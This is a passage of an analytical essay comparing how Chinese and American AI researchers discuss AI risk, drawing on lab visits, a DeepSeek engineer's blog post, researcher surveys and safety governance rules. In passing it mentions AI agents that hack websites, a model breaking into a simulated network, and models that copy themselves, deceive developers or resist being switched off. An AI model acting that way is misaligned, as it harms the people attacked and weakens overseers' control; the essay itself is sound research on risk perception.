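The reader who corrected Lambert about tribalism also criticised the engineering culture Lambert had praised. The reader wrote that building superintelligence requires people who are mature enough to take responsibility for it and can think across science, society, politics and morality, but that "a pure engineering mindset" and power often overwhelm these broader perspectives. The comment supports the visitors' description of the culture. It also shows that someone inside that culture was troubled by it, although we have only the reader's word for where they worked.

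In mid-September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post under his own name on the Chinese app WeChat about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities. Irene Zhang translates long passages of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make calculations run quickly on AI chips, and he expected AI to match him at this within six months to a year. He thought society might move toward communism, with much higher living standards for everyone, or toward the world of the video game Cyberpunk 2077, in which a few technology companies control most resources.

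He also explained why he kept working on something he expected to end his career. If he slowed down, or even sabotaged DeepSeek's training, he said, other companies would develop their models anyway and the result for him would be the same. He felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". American researchers often give the same reason for continuing to build systems they fear. By the visitors' accounts, rank-and-file engineers like him rarely have such a developed view of social risk.

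Liu feared for jobs and worried about who will control AI. In the passages Zhang translates, he does not mention AI escaping human control. His remedy was to make the most advanced AI open and cheap, which would worry someone whose main fear is misuse. He did not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to do this. In what he acknowledged was a dramatic comparison, he said that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. The post had more than 100,000 views in two days (Park, 2026, *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격*). Liu then added that he had not meant to attack Anthropic and that the views were his own.

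His colleagues don't all share his mood. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* reports that Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said in November that the opponent in AI competition is "the passing time", and that the company had released a piece of its software to help AGI arrive sooner. Such a difference between two engineers at one company is a good reason to distrust statements about what "Chinese researchers" feel.

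The views of their founder, Liang Wenfeng, are less clear. In July 2026, leaked remarks showed him putting AGI before profit and saying that DeepSeek might keep its most advanced models open, according to The Express Tribune's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). Feng's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (2026) emphasised his "restraint", meaning patience about short-term gains. The remarks show ambition but don't suggest fear of what AGI might do. But Liang also co-authored a recent DeepSeek paper warning that AI agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", as Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) points out. In December, DeepSeek published a policy that listed loss of control among its main risks, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

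Senior scientists have spoken about these dangers for longer and in more general terms. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. When he was later asked whether one can push both capability and safety, he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed an "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, forming a 45-degree line when one is plotted against the other.

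Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a founder of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the robots' intelligence was still rudimentary. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI safeguards, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that most such statements are in Chinese and that many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, which is a good reason not to dismiss them as a show for foreigners. It is less clear whether they affect anyone's work. The same article finds that Zhou's laboratory produces much of China's best research on testing for dangerous capabilities, while Huang's academy has not been a major producer of safety research. Some senior figures have done more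 than give speeches. Xue Lan, a government adviser at Tsinghua, and Zhang Hongjiang, a founding chairman of the Beijing academy, attended a meeting with Western scientists in March 2024 that drafted a statement on red lines for AI, according to ChinaTalk.

After hearing the Moonshot technicians, Colville wondered whether the public statements of university scientists such as Gao Wen and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao represented the companies driving the technology. Judging by the trip, they probably don't. Engineers don't routinely act on professors' concerns unless someone gives them the time, the tools and a reason to do so.

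Outside computer science, the discussion in China is broader still. In *2025: Young PRC Scholars Discuss AI and Society*, Cowhig (2026) describes an October 2025 conference where young Chinese scholars, some based in China and some abroad, discussed emotional manipulation by AI, political pressure on how companies align their models, and the divide between well-paid AI jobs in eastern China and badly paid data labelling in the country's west. Another reader of Lambert's article likewise wrote that plenty of Chinese scholars debate AI's effects on society, but added that they rarely talk to the people who build it.

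Western coverage can blur these distinctions. In June 2026, experts told Wired that competition without cooperation carried potentially catastrophic cybersecurity risks for both countries, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). The only expert Semafor quotes works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so its summary is weak evidence of opinion inside Chinese companies.

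### Why an engineer might say little

The travellers and their readers offered several overlapping reasons for the silence the travellers met. These reasons lead to different predictions, and the differences matter for whether people notice risks. An engineer who says nothing may have noticed a risk and kept quiet about it, or may never have thought about the question.

**Temperament.** Lambert at first attributed the silence to the "extreme humility" of scientists who did not want to comment on issues they were not informed about. Many also shrugged off questions about their own companies' business as not their problem, which partly supports him. But humility should also restrain senior scientists and founders, who speculate freely about machines that surpass people, and Liu is hardly humble either. Afra Wang thought Lambert's observation was accurate but rejected his explanation as "culturally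 essentialist". Companies may hire people who would rather build things than talk, which happens in every country.

On 7 May, Lambert corrected his article, changing his explanation from humility to "upbringing and education". He wrote that these scientists had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should be organised. One of his readers added that most people in Chinese AI studied science or engineering, at universities that offer much less general education than American ones, and learned to leave ethical questions to specialists. This also accounts for the indifference to business.

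It also predicts a difference inside China. Researchers who studied abroad should have more to say about society than colleagues in the same laboratory who did not. The visitors could have checked this, since White found that most laboratories had both groups, although Kevin Xu says most of the interns he met had never studied abroad. Neither White nor Xu reports whether the two groups answered differently.

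**The political system.** In Afra Wang's account, the Chinese state decides what the future should look like and uses AI companies to build it. Questions about jobs, inequality and the meaning of human life therefore belong to the state and the academic institutions it funds. Kevin Xu argues, more practically, that American researchers who worry about AI can campaign, lobby or speak out, and might achieve something. Junior researchers in China have no such options, Xu says, "so why waste your time and energy?"

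We would then expect Chinese engineers to talk openly about technical faults and avoid social questions. Most of what the visitors heard fits this, including the frank talk about agents that hack websites, though the Moonshot technician who brought up the job market is an exception. We would also expect researchers to pay more attention to safety once the country's leaders tell them to. After Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* wrote that it was important to watch whether such signals led to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.

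China restricts speech unevenly. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* reports that censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving vehicles, and that state media have compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddite movement. China also bans independent trade unions, which have been among AI's most vocal critics in the West. Liu broke off his remarks on communism, saying he was worried about the censors, but his post stayed online and the state-owned outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically. It may have helped that he aimed his harshest words at an American company. The same criticism of DeepSeek would have been a better test of what the censors allow.

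Researchers who are afraid still form opinions and share them with friends, but those who see no use in having opinions may stop forming them, and then even a completely private conversation would reveal little. Kevin Xu's argument is about this sense of futility, which would damage a laboratory's ability to notice harm more than fear would.

Youth may explain the difference. White puts the average age of the researchers he met at around 25, and one lab told him it had high-school students on its team. If youth is the reason, older Chinese researchers should say more, and they do, although most of the outspoken ones are professors or heads of institutes with a public role. Young Americans in similar jobs should also say as little as the Chinese interns, but this is hard to check because, as Lambert points out, OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships. His American contacts were therefore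 likely to be older and more established. If this explanation is right, the difference should shrink as the Chinese workforce ages.

The Moonshot technicians themselves gave scarce computing power as a reason. That can explain why a company runs fewer experiments, but researchers don't need computing power to form an opinion. The visitors found no more interest in long-term risks at richer companies, and Colville saw the same inclination to deal with problems later at every laboratory, including those with significant computing resources.

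A chip shortage makes safety research easier to cut, but managers still have some choice over what to cut. According to Kevin Xu, some companies use three-fifths of their chips for research and one-fifth for each of the two main stages of training, while others use about half of their capacity for research. A small share of that research capacity would be enough for many tests, since even a run on AISI's hardest simulated network costs only a few hundred dollars.

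**Caution in front of foreigners.** The visitors arrived in a tense week, when even researchers who were not timid might have kept to safe answers. Chinese regulators had just ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company founded by Chinese engineers, and the government had banned some Manus executives from leaving the country. White recounts that officials had also told several leading AI companies to refuse American investment unless they had explicit approval.

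One exchange may illustrate this caution. A well-known Chinese policy expert told the group that safety researchers in China worried that any individual could now drive progress in frontier models. Colville asked directly whether the expert was worried about open-source AI. After a short pause, the expert said no, and that open source helps poorer countries develop, which is the official position. Colville gathered from private conversations during the trip that a model as powerful as Mythos would be a problem in the wrong hands.

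If caution were the main reason, people would express more worry in Chinese, among colleagues and in private. Liu's post and the senior scientists' speeches fit that prediction. The Moonshot technicians don't, because they didn't care what foreigners might think. White's account doesn't fit it well either, because he had known people at DeepSeek since the previous year and met some of them informally over coffee, but still found little talk of existential risk in the laboratories.

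Being behind the US may also matter. White suggests that Chinese researchers are less inclined to worry about problems that have not yet appeared, which is similar to the exposure explanation.

Of these reasons, the political system and education best explain why researchers readily discuss a misbehaving agent but have little to say about society. Youth probably contributes, and caution makes the gap look larger to foreigners than it is. Temperament and computing power explain less. This ranking is based mainly on one trip. A few dozen private interviews in Chinese with interns and safety staff could overturn it.

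### What Americans gain by speaking

American AI researchers also work under incentives, and theirs favour public comment. They discuss AI's dangers on X and on podcasts, and some lobby lawmakers for the policies they prefer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written in his newsletter that it is "an act of hubris or insanity" to think that building AI is without risk. Clark says he has also talked at length with the journalist Ezra Klein about AI's effects on the economy and what governments could do.

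Lambert writes that scientists in the United States do better when they promote their own work, and that fame as a "leading AI scientist" is becoming a goal in itself. He sees no Chinese equivalent of the popular podcasts by Dwarkesh Patel and Lex Fridman, which make scientists into stars, although one of his readers recommended the Chinese interviewer Zhang Xiaojun as a better version of Fridman. Lambert also sees a drawback, having heard of American laboratories paying a top researcher to stop complaining that an idea had not made it into the final model. People who are used to arguing for themselves may find it easier to warn about safety risks, but they also make more complaints unrelated to safety.

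Companies that gain influence in Washington can talk publicly about AI's effects on society without looking for harm. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of an AI race serves the companies that promote it. The story is about AI's effects on society, but its purpose is to speed up development.

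American securities law also encourages some disclosures by requiring companies to describe the main risks to their business in a prospectus. Thorbecke reports that Anthropic warned investors about existential dangers in the prospectus for its share sale.

Self-interest is not the only motive. Irene Zhang traces much of the earnestness of the American debate to effective altruism, a movement that uses careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Some people have also given up good jobs. Thorbecke describes an Anthropic researcher who quit over recursive self-improvement and warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could "kill us all" within a decade. Resigning is a far greater sacrifice than appearing on a podcast, so it is better evidence of conviction, though it doesn't show that the fear is correct.

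Liang's experience suggests that the rewards in China can instead discourage frankness. The leaked posts also quoted him on DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and on the gap between Chinese and American AI. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company suspended its second funding round after the posts spread. His remarks were commercial secrets more than warnings about AI, and an American founder might also have suffered for a similar leak. But a junior engineer watching this would have learned that frank remarks can cost a company money.

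Researchers' interest in debating AI's effects on society is a poor guide to whether they will spot a problem at work. US researchers comment publicly more often than Chinese researchers do, yet OpenAI's staff were slow to recognise the signs of the Hugging Face intrusion. The Chinese developer who was trying to keep agents from hacking websites was looking for the relevant behaviour, regardless of his or her views on the future of humanity. Freedom to speak matters more once someone has recognised a danger, because an American who is ignored inside a company can resign and tell the public why.

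It is unclear whether anyone in China believes the warning. The Chinese government has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Many Chinese engineers appear to agree. Irene Zhang found overwhelming support for Liu's post on the websites where they gather, and people there described Dario Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism. At a conference in Seoul that summer, she told a Chinese attendee who works closely with AI researchers that Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI because he believes in democracy. The man was baffled and asked whether Amodei really had no other motive.

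## What surveys of AI researchers and students show

We can learn how common a view is by asking similar people in both countries the same questions, but not from impressions from one trip or the reactions to one blog post. In the surveys that come closest to this, researchers educated in China show no general tendency to care less about harm than those educated in the United States. But this is weak evidence about Chinese laboratories, because the surveys group people by where they took their first degree, and most of the Chinese-educated respondents seem to have been working abroad.

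### Forecasts from conference authors

In May and June 2016, a team led by Katja Grace surveyed researchers who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The team contacted 1,634 people, and 352 (21%) replied. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave this a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. The figure was 28 years for those with first degrees from China and 76 years for those with first degrees from the United States.

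The size of the gap depended on the question. The two regions' forecasts differed by less than six months for replacing truck drivers, a concrete task in the near future, but by 64 years for automating every job, a remote and abstract prospect.

The team repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that Asian-educated researchers still expected human-level AI sooner than everyone else, but now by only 11 years. Zilan Qian's description of Chinese researchers as thinking human-level AI will emerge slowly would lead us to expect the opposite.

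Researchers who expect advanced AI soon may be hopeful or fearful about it, so the 2023 questions about harm are more useful here. Asian-educated researchers gave a median probability of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, while those educated in North America or Europe gave 5%. On a broader question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in both Asia and North America. The Asian-educated group gave a higher probability to extremely good outcomes (15% vs. 10%) and a lower one to moderately bad outcomes (10% vs. 15%).

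These researchers were more hopeful about AI, but no less inclined to think it could end in catastrophe. The difference between 5% and 10% may mean little, since people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. "Asia" also includes India, Japan and South Korea, and the 2023 results don't separate China from them.

### Researchers educated in China and the United States

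Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) do compare the two countries in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 authors from the same two conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw five issues from a list of 13 and rated how important it was for companies and governments to "carefully manage" each one over the next ten years. Other questions covered safety research and military work. The table gives some of the average answers by country of first degree, with the number of respondents in brackets.

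| Question and scale | Educated in the US | Educated in China |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI safety research (0 to 4) | 2.48 (56) | 1.98 (42) |
| Importance of keeping AI safe and aligned with human values (0 to 3) | 2.19 (31) | 2.53 (23) |
| Importance of preventing critical AI failures (0 to 3) | 2.57 (43) | 2.58 (22) |
| Importance of preventing abusive AI surveillance (0 to 3) | 2.50 (30) | 2.10 (27) |
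| Importance of reducing risks from US-China competition (0 to 3) | 1.90 (39) | 2.26 (17) |
| Support for work on lethal autonomous weapons (−2 to 2) | −1.24 (65) | −0.89 (41) |
| Support for work on surveillance tools (−2 to 2) | −0.34 (65) | 0.21 (43) |

Researchers educated in China knew less about safety research, but they rated alignment as more important and surveillance as less important. With so few answers, both differences in importance could be due to chance. The alignment gap is 0.34 points, with a standard error of about 0.18. When Zhang and colleagues pooled all 13 issues and adjusted for gender, workplace and location, the two groups differed by 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.08. If the groups differ at all, they probably differ more in which harms concern them than in how much harm concerns them overall.

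The question about surveillance work concerned tools for the intelligence agencies of the country where the respondent did research. For a Chinese scientist in California, that meant American agencies, so the mild support in the table does not show support for Beijing.

People educated in China also placed more trust in companies to develop AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave Tencent 1.59, compared with 0.54 from people educated in the United States, and OpenAI 1.81, compared with 1.44. Someone who trusts the companies has less reason to check on them. But the Chinese-educated researchers gave the Chinese government only 1.30, below the 2.06 they gave the European Union. That low score does not fit the impression from the laboratory visits that Chinese researchers are content to leave AI's dangers to their government. The scores for the Chinese government and the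 European Union come from only 14 and 16 answers, mostly from people who had probably left China.

The clearest regional difference was about openness. Respondents rated whether researchers should share their trained models on a scale from 0 to 5, where 4 means that researchers need a very strong reason not to share. The Asian-educated group averaged 4.04 and the North American group averaged 3.16. The gap between China and the United States alone was smaller and could be due to chance. Trained models were much less dangerous in 2019 than they are today, so some respondents may have changed their minds about open weights.

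These results weaken Nathan Lambert's view that upbringing and education explain Chinese engineers' silence about society. If Chinese schooling taught people to leave social questions to others, we would expect emigrants to keep the habit, at least for a while. The ratings show no sign of this. Those who emigrate may have been different to begin with, or may have changed after they left. It is also possible that the workplace and the political system matter more than schooling.

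The survey by Zhang and colleagues reached very few people working in China, so it cannot settle how Chinese and US researchers differ. Its questions about the American and Chinese militaries went only to respondents who did research in one of those two countries, and 116 of the 126 answers came from people in the United States. About 80% of all respondents worked in universities, so we learn less about company laboratories. The survey also predates all the models that have caused the recent alarm.

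### Surveys inside China

In 2023 Zeng Yi, who runs the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, and Kang Sun surveyed students and scholars in AI-related fields in China about "strong AI", a term that covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. According to China Brief's *Survey* (2024), 76% believed people could achieve it, and most thought this would not happen before 2050. China Brief also reports that about 90% expected it only after 2120, which seems inconsistent with the 2050 date and may be an error. China Brief gives no sample size or response rate.

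The survey had no American group, but its forecasts are later than those of the conference authors educated in China, who in 2016 gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about 2044. Differences in the samples and definitions may be enough to explain the gap.

Zeng's centre also asked a Chinese sample about pausing AI development. About 27% supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. But 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in public-facing services, so opposing a pause is a poor sign of indifference to harm.

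China Brief, a publication of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities from 18 to 20 April 2024. The organisers recruited them through online forums open only to current students and paid each between 3 and 20 yuan. They don't report a response rate, which would be hard to calculate for an open invitation. Of the students, 43% opposed and 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems. In American polls from 2023, 51% to 61% of adults supported a pause.

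That gap can't be attributed to nationality alone. The Chinese respondents were students at the country's two most prestigious universities, and not all of them were studying AI. The American respondents were adults of all ages and levels of education, surveyed about a year earlier. A fairer comparison would have been with students at Stanford and MIT in the same week.

How worried the students seemed depended on the question. Only 17% thought that AI could threaten the human race, and the students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, as American adults had in a similar poll. But when asked which AI risk concerned them most, the students gave existential risk as their second most common answer, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

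Two of the results match official Chinese positions. About 85% of the students wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, so some may have chosen politically safe answers. But not all of them were so cautious, since putting surveillance first is not the safest choice in China. Large majorities of Americans also supported regulation in several polls, so the Chinese students' support for it could easily be sincere.

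Translation is another difficulty. The organisers replaced "transformative AI" with "frontier AI" because the literal Chinese would have sounded odd. The question about cooperation is even harder to translate. *Anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", so if the Chinese version used it for "safely", a student worried about American cyberattacks and one worried about losing control of AI could have given the same answer for different reasons.

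### Whether knowledge leads to concern

The norms explanation depends on what a profession expects of its members, as well as how worried they are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closer to measuring those expectations. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 replies (about 10%). Field does not split the results by country.

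About 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. They think researchers should consider a danger that others exaggerate. A profession with many people like this could notice risks without being especially afraid of them, as the norms explanation describes. Asking staff at Moonshot and OpenAI the same questions would be very informative.

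Field's best-known finding concerns how familiar respondents said they were with ideas from safety research. These included *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents also rated their familiarity with *scalable oversight*, or methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that much scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

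The relationship is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Most of that correlation could come from a few safety specialists, who made up 9% of the sample. Most of them came through the fellowship programme that supported Field's work. They averaged 1.57 on the five-point question about whether risks are overstated, while everyone else averaged about 3.3.

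Suppose these specialists scored two points higher than the others on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale, and that scores had a standard deviation of 1.2. The difference between the two groups would then produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other 91%. In that case, the finding would mostly show that safety researchers know their field's vocabulary and take its subject seriously.

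Field also ran an experiment that could help separate cause from effect. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about AI that pursues the wrong goals. The fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. No text changed respondents' views significantly, which counts against the idea that people quickly become concerned when they hear the arguments. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment was too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. Reading for a few minutes is also very different from training in a profession that discusses these problems every day.

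The table in the 2023 survey that appears to offer stronger support is probably wrong. According to the table, 71% of researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little about them. Elsewhere in the paper, the median answer for both groups is 5%, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. Two figures in the table may have been swapped, in which case the comparison would be 41% against 34%. On the question about extinction, the median was 9% for those who had thought a lot and 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think a lot about AI's dangers because they are already concerned.

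In 2019, researchers educated in China were less familiar with safety research than their American-educated colleagues, but they rated alignment at least as highly. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant difference between Asian-educated and US-educated researchers in how highly they wanted safety research prioritized. If familiarity were the main cause of concern, the researchers educated in China should have been less concerned. Field's result therefore does little to support the norms explanation of national differences.

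Zhang and colleagues also found that researchers who were more familiar with safety research were more likely to want institutions to practise pre-publication review. In such a review, authors seriously discuss a paper's possible harms and may decide to withhold part of it. Overall, 59% supported this. Here too, people who were already concerned may have both sought out the research and favoured review, but the result at least links knowledge of safety research to support for checking for harm as part of the job.

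### Why polls of the public are a poor substitute

The Chinese and US publics differ much more than the two countries' researchers do. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) reports a 47-country survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 69% of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. An Ipsos poll published in 2022 found similar shares, 78% in China and 35% in the United States.

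American researchers often don't share the American public's views. On Zhang and colleagues' trust scale, the American public gave the US military 1.56, while researchers working in the United States gave it 0.73. The public also thought it much more important to manage the risks of competition with China than researchers in general did. In the 2023 survey, researchers educated in North America gave more probability to good outcomes from human-level AI than to bad ones. Someone guessing their view from the KPMG poll would probably have expected the reverse, although the two questions are different.

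Censorship may also distort the Chinese figure. Wang argues that we should not take public acceptance of AI in China at face value, because the state censors critics and has dismantled the independent groups that might organise opposition. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised a proposed national cyber-identification system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Anonymity would help respondents who hide their worries to report them, but it would not change the answers of those who sincerely report few worries because they have rarely come across criticism of AI. AI researchers have probably seen more of this criticism than the general public, since they read foreign papers for their work.

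### What a matched survey would need

A useful comparison would start with people who do the same jobs. For example, researchers could recruit engineers who train models, safety staff and interns from companies in both countries, and compare each group with its counterpart of similar age and experience. They would record where participants took their first degree, where they trained later and where they work now. Including people educated in China who work at American laboratories could then help separate the effects of schooling from those of the workplace.

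The answers on alignment in 2019 had a standard deviation of about 0.65. With that spread, a survey would need only about 75 people in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.3 points in a single comparison. In 2019, 31 people answered in one country and 23 in the other. Comparing several job types would take several times as many people, and the survey would also have to reach those who don't normally reply.

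The questions should ask about behaviour as well as opinion. Respondents might read that a new model has broken into a simulated company network once in ten attempts, and then say whether they would run more tests, tell a manager or carry on. Describing a case also avoids some of the ambiguity of words such as *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. Accidents and outside attacks could be covered in separate questions. Bilingual staff could translate each question into Chinese and have someone else translate it back. If everyone also rated the same few fictional cases, researchers could check whether respondents in one country tend to give higher ratings, which might explain part of the greater trust that Chinese-educated respondents expressed in 2019.

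A *list experiment* lets people answer sensitive questions without revealing their own views. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "my employer has ignored a dangerous result". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which individuals do. A precise estimate requires hundreds of respondents, who are hard to find in such a small profession. The method would be useful in both countries, since employees of an American company that is about to sell shares also have reasons to be discreet.

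To test the exposure explanation as well, the survey would have to include a question about the most capable model each person had worked with, including unreleased ones. Comparing people with similar exposure in the two countries would show whether a difference in norms remained. Companies keep secret which models people have worked with, so the answers might have to be limited to broad categories, such as whether someone had used a model months before its release.

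## Who is formally charged with weighing harm

A rule can make people check for harm regardless of their private views. The main written procedures differ in who checks, when they check and which harms count.

| Procedure | Who assesses, and when | Harms covered | If the answer is bad | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS paper checklist | Authors, when they submit a paper | Whatever the authors think relevant | Reviewers can object or ask for an ethics review | Conference rule |
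| Company frontier safety policies | The developer, usually during training and before release | Mainly weapons, hacking and automated AI research | More safeguards, delay or a halt | Voluntary |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | The largest developers, before release | Catastrophes, including loss of control | The developer must follow its own published plan | Law since January 2026 |
| China's science ethics review | A committee at the institution, before research starts | Risks to people, health and public opinion | The committee can demand changes or refuse | In force since December 2023 |
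| China's registration of public AI services | The provider, then the regulator, before launch | Mainly illegal or harmful content | The service cannot launch | In force since August 2023 |
| China's standard for AI agents | Developers of agents | Data leaks, misuse of tools and similar faults | Not yet settled | Draft |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Developers, providers and users, at every stage | Almost everything, from false answers to loss of control | Recommended countermeasures | Guidance |

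### Papers and conferences

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the conferences whose authors the surveys questioned, required every paper to include a broader impact statement. Authors had to discuss the ethics of their work and its future effects on society, good and bad, or write that this did not apply. A year later the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, where authors answer many questions, including whether the paper discusses possible negative effects on society. They may answer no if they give a reason.

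Researchers very rarely discussed potential harm before the 2020 requirement to do so. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19. Only 15 explained how the work met a need in society, and one discussed the work's potential for harm.

Requiring broader impact statements changed what authors wrote but may not have changed which harms they noticed. Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, found that authors wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, some much more specifically than others. Ashurst and colleagues (2022), who collected the statements for *AI Ethics Statements*, concluded that a conference also needs to give authors the right incentives and clear guidance. Another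 weakness is that authors write the statements when the research is finished.

The same rule applies to authors in Beijing and Berkeley, so it can't explain a difference between them. It doesn't cover engineers who work on commercial models and never submit papers.

Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, examined 26 large models that Chinese organisations released between 2020 and 2022. The papers or announcements for 12 of them discussed ethics or governance, most often bias, misuse and environmental damage. The makers of Alibaba's M6-10T, for example, warned about fake news and admitted that they could not remove all the harmful material from their training data. Jack Clark had written that the paper for another of the models discussed neither bias nor ethics, and that this was typical of Chinese research organisations.

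The count shows that Clark's generalisation was too broad, but it does not show that Chinese researchers were as attentive as American ones, because Ding and Xiao did not count American papers in the same way. Their 12 in 26 also cannot be compared with the one in 100 that Birhane and colleagues found, since large language models raise more obvious questions of misuse than most machine-learning research does. Some of the passages on the environment also advertised the model's low training cost, and Ding and Xiao warn against taking the rhetoric at face value. Most of these models predate ChatGPT and China's rules on generative AI, so the count is now mainly of historical interest.

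### What American companies have promised

A *frontier safety policy* is a company's published plan for testing its models for severe dangers and acting on the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had one by December 2025. Nine were American-owned and none was Chinese. Sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, was one of the original sixteen, but it is not on METR's list.

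Most of these policies set thresholds, in many cases before any model has reached them. OpenAI's policy has two for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat, and the "Critical" level if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

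With a threshold like this, staff know what to look for before they see it, which is a habit of American laboratories according to the norms explanation. But the company that wants to sell the model judges whether it has crossed the threshold. METR found that nine of the 12 policies set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Only seven include tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities, and without such tests a dangerous model can score just below the threshold. All 12 companies also reserve the right to change their policies.

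The policies cover few harms, most often biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. In METR's summary, only two policies, those of xAI and the South Korean company Naver, name loss of control, though others cover related dangers, such as a model that copies itself or deceives its developers. Cohere and Nvidia include unlawful discrimination. None of the 12 policies lists mass unemployment. An engineer who follows one of these policies will therefore weigh a few kinds of catastrophe and may never consider most of what the public would call harm to society.

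### What American law adds

California has turned part of this practice into law. Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and decides whether a model has reached them. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident, such as a model helping with weapons or evading its developer's control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

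California's law does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises less is less exposed to fines. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic danger only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer in another role who notices strange behaviour by accident may have to rely on more general protections.

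The full set of these duties applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 is above this compute threshold and Kimi K2 Thinking is far below it, yet Kimi K2 Thinking outscored Grok 3. A compute threshold can therefore exempt the more capable of two models. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, but it is not due to take effect until 2027.

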